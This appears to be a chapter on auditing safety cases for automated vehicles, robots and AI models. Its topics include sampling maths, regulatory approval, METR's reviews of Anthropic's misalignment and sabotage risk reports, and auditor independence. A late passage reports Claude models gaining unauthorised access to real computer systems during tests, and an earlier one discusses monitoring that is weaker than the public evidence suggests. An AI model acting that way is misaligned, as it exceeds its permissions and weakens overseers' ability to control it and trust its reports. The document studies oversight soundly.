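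The best argument for this approach is that developers can fix dangerous bugs sooner, because vehicles don't have to keep running with a known bug while an outside review is completed. Reviewing every small correction would also take assessors' time away from riskier changes. Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes a similar allowance for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. A change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned it and described it in the original technical documentation.

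Critics can reply that a good process may still produce a bad update. exida's April 2025 report assessed Codethink's process and plans rather than a particular version of CTRL OS, and Codethink had not yet submitted the final safety case. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin congratulated Codethink on a milestone but could not tell from the assessment what the system was suitable for (Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*).

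Retraining is harder to approve in advance than an ordinary correction, because it can change every weight in a network. Suppose the shuttle's approval allows any retrained detector that misses at most 1% of pedestrians. A new version misses 30 of the 5,000 pedestrians in the test set, down from 35. But it misses three of the 40 wheelchair users in the set, while the old version detected all 40. The new version meets the limit, although it may well be more dangerous for wheelchair users. The approval therefore needs separate limits for such groups, and enough test data to check them.

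Small changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to increase the shuttle's reaction time by 2%, twelve updates could increase it by 27%. The developer should compare each release with the last version that an outsider reviewed, not just with the previous release.

Advance approval seems reasonable when the limits are measurable and the developer can show what the update affects. It could have helped with the 737 MAX, if exceeding the original limit on MCAS had required a new review. An outside assessor should review the system again when an update adds a new camera, widens the ODD or changes the tests themselves. The developer usually classifies its own updates, so surveillance audits should include some that it classified as minor.

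## How an auditor tests the package

An auditor can't check everything in a large trust package. If it takes 20 minutes to read a trace link and the artifacts at both ends, one person would need more than 800 hours to check a hazard log with 2,500 links. Auditors therefore have to choose what to check and be clear about what they left out.

### Scope and completeness

Suppose a factory hires an auditor for ten days to examine the pump-hall robot. On the first day, the factory, the developer and the auditor write down what the audit covers: release 2.3, a dry and lit hall, and the claim that the robot stops at least half a metre from any person. They also agree which files, machines and staff the auditor can see, who will receive the report, and whether the developer can change it. They should settle these questions about the report early, because a developer who has already seen a bad finding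 has a reason to argue about who may read it.

The auditor then compares the package with its index and link scheme. A computer can do most of this comparison, which would reveal the missing brake test for R1.3. The auditor also checks the numbering for gaps. If the defect list jumps from 31 to 34, someone has to explain what happened to 32 and 33. They may have been duplicates, or someone may have deleted them shortly before the audit.

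### Choosing which links to follow

The auditor next follows selected claims from top to bottom. One path through the robot's package runs from hazard H1 to requirement R1, then to R1.1 on detection distance, to test T2, and to the raw scanner log. At each step, the auditor checks whether the lower item supports the one above. If it doesn't, the link is broken, even if both files exist.

An auditor can estimate how common broken links are by checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the links is broken, the chance that a random sample of n links contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one broken link. The total number of links has little effect on this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample. Checking 59 links at 20 minutes each takes about 20 hours, which fits into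 a ten-day audit. If only 1% of the links were broken, the auditor would need to check 299 for the same chance, which would take about 100 hours.

If all 59 sampled links are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the links are broken. In a log of 2,500 links, more than 100 could still be broken. If three of the 59 are broken, the best estimate of the broken share is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

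The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every broken link they read. An auditor who recognises only 80% of them has a 91% chance of finding one in a sample of 59, and would need to sample 74 links to raise that chance to 95%.

Random sampling is poor at finding a single dangerous fault. If exactly one link in 2,500 is broken, a sample of 59 has a 2.4% chance of including it. That link might connect worn brakes to a collision, in which case it matters more than a hundred broken links about log file formats. The auditor should therefore also pick links by hand, starting with those for severe hazards covered by only one test. Other good candidates are links added just before the audit and links for parts involved in earlier incidents. The auditor should report the random and hand-picked results separately, because hand-picked links can't be used to estimate the overall rate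 of broken links.

### Repeating the developer's work

Following a link shows whether the right report is in place, but the report can contain mistakes. The auditor can recalculate the 3.38-metre detection distance in a few minutes, rerun a model checker overnight, and recompute the results of the 400 stopping tests from the raw logs. In run 87, the recalculated gap might be 0.46 metres, which the developer's script had rounded to 0.5 and counted as a pass. That would raise the number of failures from two to three, and the auditor would also want to know which earlier releases used the same script.

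Some tests need to happen in front of the auditor. Witnessing a test shows that the developer follows its written procedure, but the developer can rehearse it. A test the auditor commissions is stronger evidence because the auditor chooses the conditions, such as a loaded robot on a dusty floor with a dummy appearing from behind a pump. A few tests can't establish a failure rate, since ten successful stops are compatible with a rate as high as 26%, but they are more useful for checking the package's predictions. If the package predicts a stopping distance of 0.74 metres and the auditor measures 0.95, something in the package is wrong.

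The auditor then looks for evidence against the claim in sources the developer had no reason to tidy up, such as maintenance records and complaints from factory workers. If workers have started walking in a wide arc around the robot, they may know of a danger that isn't in the hazard log.

An auditor can use interviews to learn how the records were made. The auditor should talk to the test engineer without the manager in the room and ask about particular events. "Show me the last test you had to stop early" is harder to answer from a script than "Do you record all your tests?" The engineer's account is evidence too, so the auditor has to check it.

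In the final report, the auditor gives the findings, their seriousness and the limits of the work. For example, the auditor might report reading 59 randomly chosen links and 40 hand-picked ones, finding none broken, and not seeing the scanner's source code because the supplier withheld it. "We found no broken links" would be misleading without those details.

### What EU and UN authorities do

Vehicle approval authorities follow much the same order. Under the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, an assessor considers the relevant scenarios, examines the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management system, and has the vehicle tested. The assessor also checks the credibility of any simulations and the arrangements for in-service reporting.

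The authority assesses the safety concept by spot-checking selected hazards. For each one, it must establish that the argument is understandable and logical, and that the manufacturer has implemented it in the vehicle. The manufacturer must also have completed its validation plan. The regulation sets no sample size, so the assessment depends heavily on which hazards the assessor picks.

The assessor then tests the vehicle on a track and on the road to check whether it behaves as the documents describe. The assessor also sends false signals to a unit to simulate a fault inside it, and compares the vehicle's reaction with the hazard analysis.

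To audit the safety management system, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures, which a manual alone can't show. A good method is to choose one real event, such as a test driver's report of late braking, and trace how the company handled it. The auditor would expect to find an investigation, a decision by someone with the authority to make it, a change to the hazard log and a repeated test.

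The UN rules adopted in June 2026 combine an audit of the safety management system with an assessment of the safety case and confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs records that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' competence also covers authorities that only recognise another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that it applies only to the authority granting the approval. A country that recognises an approval may therefore depend on an audit that its own experts never saw.

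Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with the regulations. They also found that most existing standards contained little about autonomy, so a system could comply with them while important questions about its behaviour remained unanswered.

### PRISSMA's proposals

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, tried to fill this gap for vehicles that use AI. In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that none of the EU's performance requirements for automated driving mentions a possible AI component. Their recommendations cover robustness, traceability and whether people can understand the system's outputs, as well as ordinary performance.

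The project treats the vehicle as part of a larger transport system that can include remote supervision and roadside sensors. An assessment has to define the mission and the AI subsystems under test. It must also divide the checks among audit, simulation, tests in a controlled environment and tests on open roads, and give a reason for each requirement it leaves out. For a shuttle, the assessor might use simulation for near-collisions, a track for emergency stops, open roads for ordinary traffic, and an audit for the training data.

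The project's shuttle trial in Paris shows why exclusions need a reason. Its list of manoeuvres places roundabouts and U-turns outside the ODD because the test track had none. This is reasonable for a trial on that track, but for a public service an auditor would have to compare the exclusions with the actual route, which may include roundabouts or U-turns.

PRISSMA also planned to extend its work from a shuttle on a fixed route to a delivery robot that moves freely within an area. An auditor can ride the entire fixed route in an afternoon, but the robot can take far more paths, so the auditor has to go back to sampling them.

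### Audits of driverless-car companies

Developers sometimes hire auditors when no law requires it. In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company it had hired, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which staff help cars in ambiguous situations. Waymo reported a favourable outcome but did not publish the safety case or the auditor's working papers, so an outsider can't tell how many claims TÜV SÜD traced to raw data.

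An audit of a safety case programme, unlike an audit of a car, can show that Waymo has a sound method for deciding whether a release is safe. An auditor could conclude this while disagreeing with some of the decisions made with that method.

The investigation of Cruise's October 2023 crash made much more information public. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and Cruise also hired the engineering company Exponent to examine the car. Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise published the findings in January 2024, with parts of the technical analysis blacked out.

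Cruise paid for this work, and the result was still damaging to the company. But Cruise had already lost its permits and federal investigators were involved, so it had strong reasons to be open, while a company with a clean record and a launch date has fewer reasons to be open.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has had several outside reviews, and the published results include disagreements. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument's eight main claims cover what the models can do, whether they are misaligned, and the safeguards that would limit the harm.

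Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This difference affects how long the conclusion lasts. If a robot is safe because it is too slow to hurt anyone, a faster motor removes the reason, whereas an argument that its scanner reliably detects people is more likely to still hold. A more capable model could similarly remove METR's grounds for agreeing, so the October review offers little reassurance about the next model.

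The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This criticism is serious because a method that would give a low-risk result either way provides almost no evidence that the risk is low.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader could not have discovered this from the public report.

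The review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. According to METR, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

METR had found a similar pattern in Anthropic's previous risk report. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered the evidence in the report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

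### What more access changes

An auditor who sees only a finished report can find mistakes in its reasoning but cannot discover facts that the developer left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. Comparing the two lets a reviewer judge whether the redactions mislead the public.

In September 2026, METR (2026) published an unpaid evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities. In November, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much deeper access. The table compares these two with the October review.

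| Subject | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Research abilities of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment (October) | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research (November) | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

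METR had the deepest access, but most of the best evidence was missing from its report. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it described the important redactions where it could. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

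Access still affected the findings. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

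Anthropic has since moved towards permanent access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says the team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. However, the November redactions show that evaluators can be free to publish a verdict but not the reasons for it.

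Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify cleanly. Cotra thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, admits that perfect transparency isn't possible. For example, METR's report on one incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

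For vehicles, a regulator can read the confidential evidence on the public's behalf. Where no regulator has that power, publication is the main check on the auditor.

### Independence, payment and liability

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably force METR to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

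METR's willingness to publish criticism is some evidence against this. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator who might lose access next month has a reason to be tactful, even if unpaid.

It can be hard to find an auditor who is both competent and independent, because the people best able to audit a new kind of system have often worked for the company that built it, or have friends who do. The EU requires assessors of automated vehicles to be competent in the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and to understand how cybersecurity affects the hazards those standards cover. Few people have all of this knowledge, and manufacturers want to hire them too.

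There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

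Carmakers have some of the same freedom as those factories. A manufacturer can choose the EU country where it applies for approval, and it pays for the assessment. Assigning technical services at random would reduce their incentive to be lenient, but there may be too few qualified assessors to do this.

Delegating approval to a developer's staff creates a conflict of interest even when the regulator is independent, as when the FAA let Boeing's staff approve safety analyses for the 737 MAX. Regulators delegate because developers have more engineers and know the system better. A reasonable compromise is for the developer's staff to do the analysis and for the regulator to repeat a random sample of it and decide whether to accept it.

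Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the notified body TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or inspect the products, but had to act on evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. With too much liability, however, auditors may refuse to examine new technology or may write reports too narrow to be useful.

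### The comparison with financial audit

Financial auditors also work from samples, depend on records that the client prepared, and are paid by the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the following year after a huge accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consultancy to the American public companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect the auditors.

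Safety auditors could adopt both of these measures, but other parts of financial auditing are harder to copy. Accountants share detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, while safety engineers have no comparable rule for how much testing in rain a driving system needs. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but often nobody outside the developer's company saw how a robot behaved in a test. Accounts also mostly describe the past year, whereas a safety case is a prediction of how a system will behave in situations it may not have encountered.

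### Automated auditing

The best argument for automating audits is the amount of material to check. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that occasional audits of documents can't keep up with software agents that change quickly and run in many places at once. It proposes that software collect evidence continuously, record each check as a pass or a fail, and combine the results into a current status for the whole organisation. Companies already monitor computer security in a similar way.

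Lupo and colleagues tried the approach by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They also rated their framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark they had designed, after finding gaps in all thirteen existing frameworks. An independent test would be more convincing. Turning evidence into success or failure also discards detail. For example, 398 passes out of 400 could be recorded as a "success", which would hide the case of the crouching worker.

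Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts of tests that had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling files for an outside reader, METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

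Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 400 working years to read the 9.2 million. Random sampling would not have helped either, because a sample would have to cover 53% of all the transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four incidents.

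But an automated auditor can repeat its mistakes across the whole package, and a developer who has a copy of the auditor can adjust the records until they pass. A model that reviews transcripts of closely related models may also share their blind spots. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That review may well catch errors, but it can't count as independent.

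Auditors can measure how well such a tool works by planting faults. If an auditor hides 60 broken links in a copy of the package and the tool finds 54, it detects about 90% of faults of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80% to 96%. If it also reports 45 real broken links, there are probably about 50 in total. This estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and faults that an engineer invents quickly will probably be easier to find.
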